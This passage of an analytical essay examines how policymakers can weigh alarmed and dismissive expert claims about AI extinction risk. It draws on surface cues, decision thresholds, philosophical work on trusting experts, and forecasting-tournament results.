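| Alarmed, categorical: "Everyone Dies" | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bestseller | No: don't build it |
| Alarmed, cautious: "extreme caution" | Yes, though calmly worded | No | Some | No: safeguards and coordination |
| Dismissive, categorical: not worried "at all" | Not in the claim, but in the delivery | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reading |
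| Dismissive, cautious: "not an impossibility" | No | No | Some | No: put present harms first |

Four statements picked to fill four positions can't show how often alarmed or dismissive claims trigger a cue, and another scorer might score some cells differently. LeCun's row could total two, three or four cues, depending on whether his delivery counts as drama and whether a claim that nothing needs doing counts as unactionable.

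### Which side can avoid which cue

The two cautious statements differ mainly on drama. Both hedge, but only Pachocki describes a danger to everyone. Other alarmed people also sound dramatic when they speak cautiously. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Hinton, on the BBC in September 2026, called a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction a reasonable estimate. The number is moderate and he was answering a question, but the claim is still dramatic because it is about extinction. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible". They can avoid the drama cue that way, but only by not telling the public what they think.

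LeCun had more choice in his wording. In the same interview he called Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism a "complete disaster", and he could have dropped both remarks without weakening his claim that AI won't kill everyone.

Dismissive writers do use plenty of dramatic language. The headline of Ball's article in *Prospect* begins "We're all going to die". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that helping OpenAI and Anthropic grow may prove "one of the worst things humanity has ever done". But these writers could deny that AI will cause extinction without using dramatic language, while nobody can warn of extinction without mentioning it.

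Claims on either side can sound certain, and a headline may be worded differently from the argument. Marcus rules out extinction by 2030 in his headline, but his text is milder. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and he presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Among the alarmed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

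If anything, this cue counts more against dismissive people, because an estimate near zero sounds certain and an alarming 10% does not. They can avoid sounding certain by saying the danger is too speculative to estimate.

A claim can pass or fail the actionability cue depending on whether the cue requires remedies or evidence. Two days after Coxon's post, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he named no project to shut down, no legislation to pass and no leader who should resign. She also wanted screenshots and emails as evidence of negligence. Coxon could have supplied the remedies without the evidence, or the reverse.

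LeCun doesn't expect a catastrophe, so he has no reason to propose a programme to prevent one. His claim fails if the rule is "distrust claims that offer no remedy", but passes if the rule is "distrust claims that leave an official unsure what to do", because the advice is to carry on. Most people who use the cue probably have the second rule in mind and don't notice that every reassuring claim passes it. Richards and colleagues go beyond reassurance by describing checkpoints that would make extinction a more realistic threat, such as full automation of mining, power generation and chip-making, so an official who believed them would know what to watch for.

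### What the press covers

In September 2026 the media cue would have applied mostly to alarmed claims. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, and he appeared on CNN the evening after posting it. The French journalist Cerf (2026), who interviewed the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, wrote in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that alarmism had become "the dominant discourse in just a few weeks". Marcus called Coxon "the media darling of the moment".

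But the same surge in coverage also included dismissive claims. On September 14 The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), and The New World ran another attack on "apocalyptic AI fantasies". The Next Web covered LeCun's interview within a day, in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). An official who distrusted claims because they were widely covered that month would have had to distrust both the warnings and the rebuttals.

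A cue based on media coverage would affect different claims in different years. In 2018, nearly 60% of British news articles on AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. By early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, British headlines were often sensational and tended to stress warnings, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A policymaker relying on the cue would have become more sceptical of the case for AI safety between those years, even though the case had not weakened.

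Researchers who count articles find that extinction takes up less of the coverage than its headlines suggest. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They had a language model summarise the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven types of risk. The model's sorting agreed well with their own on a sample of 300. The final set had 12,385 articles, many of which covered several risks.

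Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1% covered misuse by malicious people. Only 20.0% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the category that includes extinction. That category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so the share covering extinction must be smaller.

An official's impression would also depend on which outlets she reads. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or "annihilate" humankind, while left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot with weak guardrails. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, so their sample leaves out most paywalled journalism. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries, reports a similar result. Existential risk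 came fifth of six types, ahead only of environmental risk, though it came fourth in Europe.

Neither count separates articles that endorse a warning from articles that mock it, and both end well before autumn 2026. No published study appears to have measured coverage by position, which an official would need before concluding that the media favour one side. The closest evidence comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who say in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that criticism of existential risk sometimes gets extensive media coverage but has received little rigorous academic treatment. They give examples but no count. If they are right, a listener who distrusts ideas that are better known from newspapers than from journals should apply that distrust to the dismissive side as well.

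### Nobody has measured the penalty

Even if a cue appears equally often in alarmed and dismissive claims about AI, listeners could penalize one side more for it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge alarmed claims more harshly than dismissive ones for the same fault.

To test whether officials apply the certainty cue evenly, a researcher could write a cautious and a categorical version of one alarmed claim and one dismissive claim, show each official one of the four at random, and ask how credible it is. If categorical wording lowered credibility ratings equally for both claims, officials would be applying the cue evenly. The design wouldn't work as well for drama, because an extinction claim has no undramatic version to compare it with.

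In the closest experiment to this question, a 2025 study described by the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who were exposed to apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to its present harms. This is evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract the public. But the study didn't test whether the cues treat alarmed and dismissive claims equally, and it doesn't show whether people believed the warnings.

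### The defence of unequal treatment

Treating the two sides unequally could be right. If alarmed claims are wrong more often than dismissive ones, a cue that counts mostly against alarmed claims may not mislead anyone. Defenders of unequal treatment usually give two reasons to think alarmed claims are wrong more often.

The principle that extraordinary claims need more evidence is sound up to a point. Someone who starts with a 1% estimate that AI will cause a catastrophe needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, just to reach even odds, but needs very little evidence to remain unworried.

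The claim that AI could cause human extinction is both extraordinary and dramatic because the outcome is so extreme. A person who starts at 1% because extinction would be unprecedented, and then lowers the estimate because the claim sounds apocalyptic, has counted the same fact twice. She can start low or discount the claim for sounding dramatic, but she needs a separate reason to do both.

The other reason is that past predictions of doom have mostly failed. Ball (2026) makes a version of this argument about AI in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, stating that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. This would discount LeCun as well as Hubinger, since LeCun has just founded an AI company. The record of past alarms about other hazards is mixed, and nobody has a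 fair count of it. A perfect record of failure is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction than against predictions of earthquakes, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of extinction.

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine physicists who have learned to grow nuclear bombs without understanding how they work. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn of deadly radiation, and the rest reply that there are always people predicting doom. That reply is inadequate in the story because it doesn't address the radiation. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that disagreement among AI scientists is a sign of an immature field. If nobody understands these systems well, there is good reason to worry about them, but it is also harder to justify being sure that everyone dies.

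### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that the two sides should face different standards, but thinks the defenders of unequal treatment have them the wrong way round. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So a warning of catastrophe needs only modest support to deserve attention, while dismissing it requires a very strong case.

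He borrows the underlying idea from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to convict as few innocent ones as possible. Both set their standard of evidence according to which mistake would be worse.

Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. He objects that the journal lacked expertise to match that of the scientists it dismissed, and that it also attacked their motives. He argues that safety experts will inevitably bring unwelcome news, and that people whose plans would suffer have their own reasons to disparage them.

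Price also tries to quantify how much risk is acceptable. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could cause human extinction. The comparison is shaky because a flight is one of many similar events and passengers can choose not to board. Still, it shows how far a figure like Hinton's 10% is above any risk that people accept elsewhere.

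This argument is about when to act on a claim. A frightening claim doesn't become more probable because ignoring it would be harmful. Price could agree that a dramatic or certain tone should slightly lower an official's estimate of that probability and still think the official should take the warning seriously.

### When a cue would change the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 1, the catastrophe would cost 100, and the precaution would prevent it half the time. The average saving from acting is:

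chance of catastrophe × 0.5 × 100

The average saving is more than 1 whenever the chance is above 2%. An official who thinks the chance is 10% would expect to save 5 by spending 1.

She then notices that the warning has a cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against it. Her odds that the danger is real fall from 1:9 to 1:13.5, or a chance of about 7%. Spending 1 would save her about 3.4, so she should still act.

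| Estimate before any cue | After one cue | After four independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

One cue changes the official's decision only if her initial estimate was between 2% and about 3%. All four cues together would leave a 10% estimate just above the threshold, even at a strength that nobody has shown them to have. If she has also heard someone dismiss the danger with complete certainty, she should discount that claim too, which would bring her estimate back up.

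But if the measure costs 5 instead of 1, it is worth taking only when the probability is above 10%, and a single cue would reverse the decision by lowering a 12% estimate to about 8%. So a warning might reasonably persuade an official to support incident reporting but not to halt AI development.

Critics of this kind of reasoning compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Richards and colleagues point out that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument would put extinction ahead of every other problem, however unlikely it was. Price concedes that someone could abuse his principle to block almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster, but he replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny.

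The objection does not apply to the example above, where the loss is finite and the threshold is 2%, not one in a billion. Richards and colleagues have a better point about resources. Governments pass only so many laws a year, so time spent on extinction is time taken from surveillance, fraud or climate change. The threshold should account for this displaced work. If the measure costs 1 in money and displaces other work worth 3, acting gives up 4 in total and the threshold rises to 8%. A 10% estimate would then justify acting, but the lower estimate left after applying the cue would not.

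### Can anyone supply the probability?

All of this needs a starting estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a usable one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they go through three ways of justifying a probability to a skeptic:

- A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI.
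- A forecaster can calculate from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI.
- A forecaster can rely on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their best evidence is how much the judgements differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 0.38%. Under the 2% threshold, only the experts' figure would justify the precaution. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, so the choice of whom to ask would make more difference than even a valid surface cue of the strength in the example, which shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5.

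Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show whom to ask. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates the rarest risks, but it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, about events of every probability. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under the same scoring rule. A patient researcher could collect that many, but they would be about other rare events, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

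Price answers the general objection in advance. Officials often have to rely on rough, contested probabilities from expert judgement. They have nothing better to use when they must choose, and they cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is one of the options. In the example, an official who declines to spend 1 because no probability is reliable acts as if she thought the risk was below 2%, so she is relying on an estimate even if she does not write it down.

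Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this ignores the people whom restrictions would burden. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities and their opponents need not. Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, because missing a catastrophe would be so harmful. He is more worried about failing to prevent a disaster, while they are more worried about a government coercing people needlessly. Their rule seems right for a ban on releasing powerful models openly, which would heavily burden people who have done no harm. It is much less persuasive for a rule that companies must report accidents.

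They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose measures that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". Better computer security is an obvious candidate because it would help against ordinary criminals as well as rogue AI. An official could adopt such measures without deciding whether Pachocki or LeCun is right, or judging how credible either of them sounds.

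One reader of the essay replied that if the probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the two can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. The reader also asked why governments shouldn't check that their policies would be good enough if the risk is high.

That second question exposes a gap in the advice to take only measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. An official would adopt those measures without considering catastrophe. Suppose better security pays for itself by stopping ordinary crime, and also cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. At a 10% risk of losing 100, it reduces the expected loss by 1. The precaution that works half the time reduces it by 5 and costs 1, for a net gain of 4, but an official following the advice would reject it because it would be wasted if the risk turned out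 to be negligible. An official could instead adopt the security measure now and keep the precaution ready, if she expects clearer evidence while there is still time to act.

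## How can a non-expert choose between experts?

An official who wants to know the probability of an AI catastrophe has to decide whose estimate to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert's figure was eight times the median superforecaster's, and she can't check the reasoning behind either. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a non-expert can only trust an expert blindly, because she lacks the evidence and training that led the expert to the conclusion. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that she may still have good reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's, even if she can't follow either.

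He gives the example of a person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to someone nearby describe the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Although the blindfold is a fact about the speaker and not about the cars, it is enough to discredit the descriptions.

Goldman says that when two experts disagree, a novice can consider how each performs in argument, how many other experts agree with each, how people who can judge expertise rate the two, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He is cautious about all five and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

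### Performance in argument

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only a specialist can tell whether they are true. But a novice can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent doesn't answer the objections she raises, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth answers, but considers them much weaker evidence because coached witnesses give them too.

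Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, doubts that even the stronger sign is very useful. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, including those she can't answer, and a novice who can't follow the content wouldn't notice. Fluency also conflicts with the certainty cue, because the same assured reply would count for the expert as a sign of preparation and against her as a sign of overconfidence.

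In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposes a narrower test: whether someone whose claim has been publicly refuted keeps repeating it without answering the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A paleontologist responds by listing a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the first speaker just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the speaker hasn't answered the paleontologist.

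But if he says that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, he passes the test, even though they weren't. Anderson's test therefore rules out only people who don't answer their critics. It would rule out few prominent people in the AI dispute, because writers on both sides publish replies.

### Agreement and independence

How much a large majority of experts should count as evidence depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the subject by polling the followers.

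He shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim, X the fact that a first expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does. Then:

odds of H after hearing both = odds before × [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

P(X | H) is the chance that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. The first bracket is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the second bracket is what the second expert adds. If the second expert copies the first on everything, both chances in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the second expert's belief doesn't change the odds any further.

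Even partial copying can make the second expert's agreement uninformative. If the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, the bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Given what the first expert said, the second's agreement is further evidence for the claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a teacher and ten followers accept a claim, and two investigators working separately reject it. The teacher and the investigators each get such questions right two times in three. The teacher's support doubles the odds that the claim is true, the followers' support leaves them unchanged, and each investigator's rejection halves them. If the odds were even at the start, they are now 1:2, a 33% chance that the claim is true. A listener who treated all eleven supporters as independent would double the odds eleven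 times and halve them twice, and would be 99.8% sure that the claim is true.

Experts can be partly independent even if they have read each other's work. For example, a critic might study a teacher's reasons and look for mistakes. If she accepts 90% of his true claims and 60% of his false ones, her agreement raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 1.5. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely she was to notice if he was wrong.

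In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip reports an objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who doubts that real experts ever copy each other completely, since they do at least some checking before they pass a view on. Even a little checking can add up. If each of the ten followers were just 7% more likely to agree with the teacher when he was right than when he was wrong, and each checked separately, their agreement would double the odds that he was right and bring the claim back to even. If all ten relied on the same check, it would count only once. However, a novice has little hope of telling whether the figure is 7% or zero.

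The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. In his view, a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

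A count of experts can also include people who aren't experts. Anderson describes the Oregon Petition, which claimed 31,072 signatures from scientists who rejected the consensus on climate change. Only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of that group at random, it found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

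### Credentials and other appraisals

Goldman treats degrees, licences and professional ratings as appraisals by other experts. A university awards a doctorate in chemistry when its chemists are satisfied that the candidate has mastered their methods and accepts the basic facts of the field. Credentials therefore depend on agreement among experts, and a profession can award credentials for skills that its members don't have.

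Anderson ranks credentials on an eight-level scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists from unrelated fields are a little higher, and active researchers in the field are near the top, just below the leaders who win its major prizes. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can use the scale. Her test case is climate change. In 2010, the first few results of a simple search led to surveys of expert opinion. In one of them, 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

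Climate change may be an unusually easy case. Michael Fuerstein, who commented on an early version of her paper, objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up a mass of confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. AI risk is more like supply-side economics. Hinton and LeCun are both on the top rung of the ladder as Turing Award winners, so it could help an official rule out a much weaker source but not choose between the two of them.

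Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. Worsnip describes a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says it is arrogant for a layperson to expect to settle a question alone when the experts can't. But an official who suspends judgement must still decide whether to take precautions, and doing nothing is one of the options, as Price pointed out.

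People also weigh credentials unevenly. In an experiment Anderson cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants the photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed climate authors.

| What the author said about global warming | Egalitarian, communitarian participants who called the author a trustworthy expert | Hierarchical, individualist participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 89% | 23% |
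| Low risk | 51% | 86% |

The credentials were equally strong in every case, so participants were partly judging the author by the conclusion. The philosopher Johnny Brennan's remedy is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. As Levy (2024) explains in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, this means novices should examine how they judge experts as well as the experts themselves. An official could ask whether the same CV would impress her as much if the expert had reached the opposite conclusion. This might expose a double standard, but it wouldn't tell her which expert is right.

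Brennan also points out that a novice may not know whether an expert is speaking outside their own field. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Levy thinks the problem is worse than Brennan realised, because climate science draws on physics, so Happer's training doesn't show that he is speaking outside his field. An official would have the same problem with Tegmark, who is also a physicist, or Bender, who is a linguist. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on how the systems work, how companies will use them and how governments will respond, and nobody is an expert in all of these.

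### Interests and honesty

It is often easier to find out who pays an expert than whether the expert is right. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a reader who knew only the sponsor would have good reason to give a favorable company-sponsored report less weight.

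Checking experts for self-interest is less useful when both have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its findings to win funding. Guerrero adds that disclosing an interest helps little if everyone already knows about it. A patient learns little from hearing that a surgeon earns money by operating. Both sides of the AI dispute accuse each other of self-interest, so an official would need to compare their motives.

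Guerrero also separates four questions that are easy to confuse: whether someone is an expert, whether they know more than a rival, whether they are saying what they believe, and whether a particular statement is likely to be true. A conflict of interest mainly affects the last two. The head of an AI company may know a great deal about AI and still have a reason to mislead a legislator about it.

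Guerrero would judge experts' sincerity by what he calls their record of epistemic integrity. Bad signs include faking data, quoting opponents out of context, hiding unfavorable results and giving paid opinions that contradict what the expert has said elsewhere. Anderson's similar list includes going to the press or politicians before presenting the case to other experts. This sign resembles the media cue but is fairer, because experts can choose whom to tell first but not how many reporters cover the story.

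A person's own exposure to the risk is sometimes informative. Guerrero recalls that the officials responsible for protecting a Chinese airline from the year 2000 computer problem were on one of its planes at midnight. Passengers didn't need to understand the software to see that the officials had a strong reason to fix it. An ordinary bet against human extinction wouldn't be informative in the same way, because nobody would be alive to collect if the bettor lost.

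### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. But this seems paradoxical, because if novices can't judge answers in a field, they can't tell whether an expert's past answers were right.

His solution is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly predicts such things correctly, novices can infer that the person knows something they don't, even if they don't understand the method. Success is especially impressive when there were many possible answers, as in landing a spacecraft on the moon, because a guess would almost certainly fail.

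An expert's track record can also support trust in people who don't have one. If an expert has proved reliable, the students she trains and the colleagues she recommends are probably better than average too. Goldman thinks this could give novices a reason to rely on credentials and expert agreement, although some experts are better teachers than others.

Luck can produce an excellent record if enough people make predictions. If 1,000 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, about one would probably get all ten right, and that person would get the media attention. A novice should therefore choose the expert first and then count all of that expert's predictions, including those the expert no longer mentions.

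An expert's track record also has to show the relevant skill. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, researchers who have built successful AI systems have shown that they can build them, but this is weaker evidence that they can judge whether a much more powerful system would be safe.

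Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find the track records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness. Officials have more time than jurors and can consult scored forecasts about AI, but no expert has a track record of predicting human extinction.

### Levy's objection

Levy accepts that these criteria describe reliable experts and that people use them. He objects that in a long-running dispute, a novice would need to be an expert to use them well.

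The independence test shows the problem most clearly. Climate contrarians often accept that most scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To judge that accusation, a novice would need to know how much scientists normally rely on each other. They do so a great deal. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's part of the work. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and ignore a line of research because colleagues have given up on it. The right amount of deference also varies between subfields. When Marshall found that the RAND report's footnotes led to the same few writers, he couldn't tell from the footnotes alone whether those writers were a closed circle of believers or had done the early work in a young field.

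Track records have a similar problem, because experts may disagree about what counts as success. Levy's example is the dispute over COVID lockdowns, in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring indirect harm to health. Experts still disagree even about how the 2008 recession affected deaths. Researchers have linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If specialists can't agree on this, a novice can't easily score their predictions. Levy adds that when a record is clear enough for everyone to read, the dispute doesn't usually last.

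He then compares novices with epistemic trespassers, a term philosophers use for experts who judge questions outside their own field. A specialist in how viruses evolve has no special ability to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If trained scientists become unreliable when they leave their field, a novice who decides which of two scientists is right is likely to be at least as unreliable. People who realise they reached a conclusion this way have a reason to doubt it.

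According to Levy, people who check credentials are extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts a famous university will trust its professors. A *New York Times* reader and a Fox News viewer may both believe an expert because of the job title their chosen outlet gives. Both are responding sensibly to the information available, and checking more carefully would probably lead them back to sources they already trust. The criteria are therefore least useful to the people who need them most, who either don't know whom to trust or trust the wrong people.

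Levy would rather change the information environment than train novices. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, societies developed trade associations and new laws to protect buyers from bad goods. He wants similar protections for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-supported claims. He admits that this would be difficult and would give governments and companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

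### How much of the objection holds

*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) supports part of Levy's case. It compares Goldman's criteria with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess what others tell them. People already consider a speaker's past performance and incentives, and whether the majority agrees, so a list of criteria may tell them little new. But the paper also stresses that novices differ in competence and often depart from these habits, so a reminder may help some of them but not others.

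Levy has since helped refine the comparison with trespassing. In *Mind the guardrails*, he and Varley argue that judging a question outside one's field is defensible more often than most philosophers think, if the person has relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of when and to whom to defer. A former prosecutor in a legislature might reasonably judge whether an AI company hid a test result, but should be much slower to judge what the result means for more powerful systems.

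In *The emergent basis of expert trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte model how trust could develop through reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat choices that worked out well. This plausibly explains how people come to trust a mechanic or a weather forecaster, but not how they would come to trust someone who warns of extinction.

*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* distinguishes believing an expert from following their recommendation, and argues that the second raises difficulties of its own. An official might reasonably believe a computer scientist who says that a model can help people write malware, but doubt the scientist's advice to ban it, because that advice also depends on what the ban would cost and who would pay for it.

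These papers do not answer the main part of Levy's objection. A novice who tries to decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right by comparing their credentials, supporters and motives will soon run into questions that only an expert could answer. But an official often needs to settle only a narrower question, such as whether an expert predicted a particular event and whether it happened, or whether three reports all rely on the same survey. She can answer these questions without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

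Levy also sets a higher standard than a policymaker needs. He asks whether Goldman's criteria can distinguish people who trust well from those who trust badly. A policymaker would benefit from a check that was only modestly informative, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 1.5, as long as she didn't treat it as proof. Nobody appears to have measured such a ratio for any of the criteria in the AI dispute.

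His remedy faces a version of his own objection, because someone has to decide which news sources are reliable and which experts are real. Officials can avoid part of this difficulty with rules that don't require them to pick a side. For example, a legislative committee could ask every expert witness to disclose their funding and supply a dated list of past predictions.

Guerrero, who also thinks that novices need help from institutions, proposes a public database that would list experts' credentials, past successes and records of integrity. A committee could then draw its witnesses at random from the qualified people in the database, so that neither side could pick only experts who agreed with it. If the committee polled 100 of these people at random and 60 saw a serious danger, the share of all the qualified people who saw one would probably be between 50% and 70%. The result would still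 depend on whom the database admitted, so it wouldn't help an official who doesn't trust the people running the database.

### What is hardest to fake

The four surface cues concern how a claim sounds or how others receive it, and a speaker can change most of them in a few hours. Goldman's criteria mostly concern the speaker's past actions and connections to other people, which usually take longer to change. Nobody appears to have measured how easily people fake each sign, so the last column is a rough judgement.

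| Sign in a speaker's favor | How someone with a weak case could fake it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, hedged wording | Rewrite the speech | Very easy |
| A proposed remedy | Add one | Very easy |
| Little media attention | Turn down interviews | Easy, but costs the speaker an audience |
| Good performance in argument | Hire a coach | Easy with money |
| Many supporters | Collect signatures from non-experts or followers | Moderate |
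| Strong credentials | Recruit a real professor or found an institute | Moderate |
| No conflict of interest | Hide the source of the money | Moderate, with a risk of exposure |
| Good track record | Publicise only the successes | Easy if the speaker keeps the record, hard if someone else does |

Organised groups have acquired several of the credibility cues that are harder to obtain. Levy notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to campaigns that cast doubt on established science. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, partly to win friends among experts. The credentials and the research were real, so a novice who checked only for fakes would have missed the problem.

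A sign of credibility is hard to fake when it is much harder for a speaker with a weak case to produce than for a speaker with a strong one. Hedged wording is easy to fake because both can produce it without effort. A complete record of predictions is hard to fake if someone else chose and scored the questions, because being right is the only dependable way to make the record look good.

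## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate?

Several groups have made predictions about AI on questions that someone else chose and scored, and enough outcomes are now known to compare the groups' accuracy. The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The same tournament produced the two estimates of extinction risk from AI that an official has to choose between, 0.38% and 3%.

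### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

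The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but it couldn't do this for extinction by 2100. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments work badly for such questions because feedback comes so slowly, and had proposed reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant also predicts the others' answers, and the closest predictions win. The hope is that someone who can predict the judgement of well-informed people has thought hard about the question.

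But reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing the other forecasters. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the specialists. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists.

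| What AI does by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

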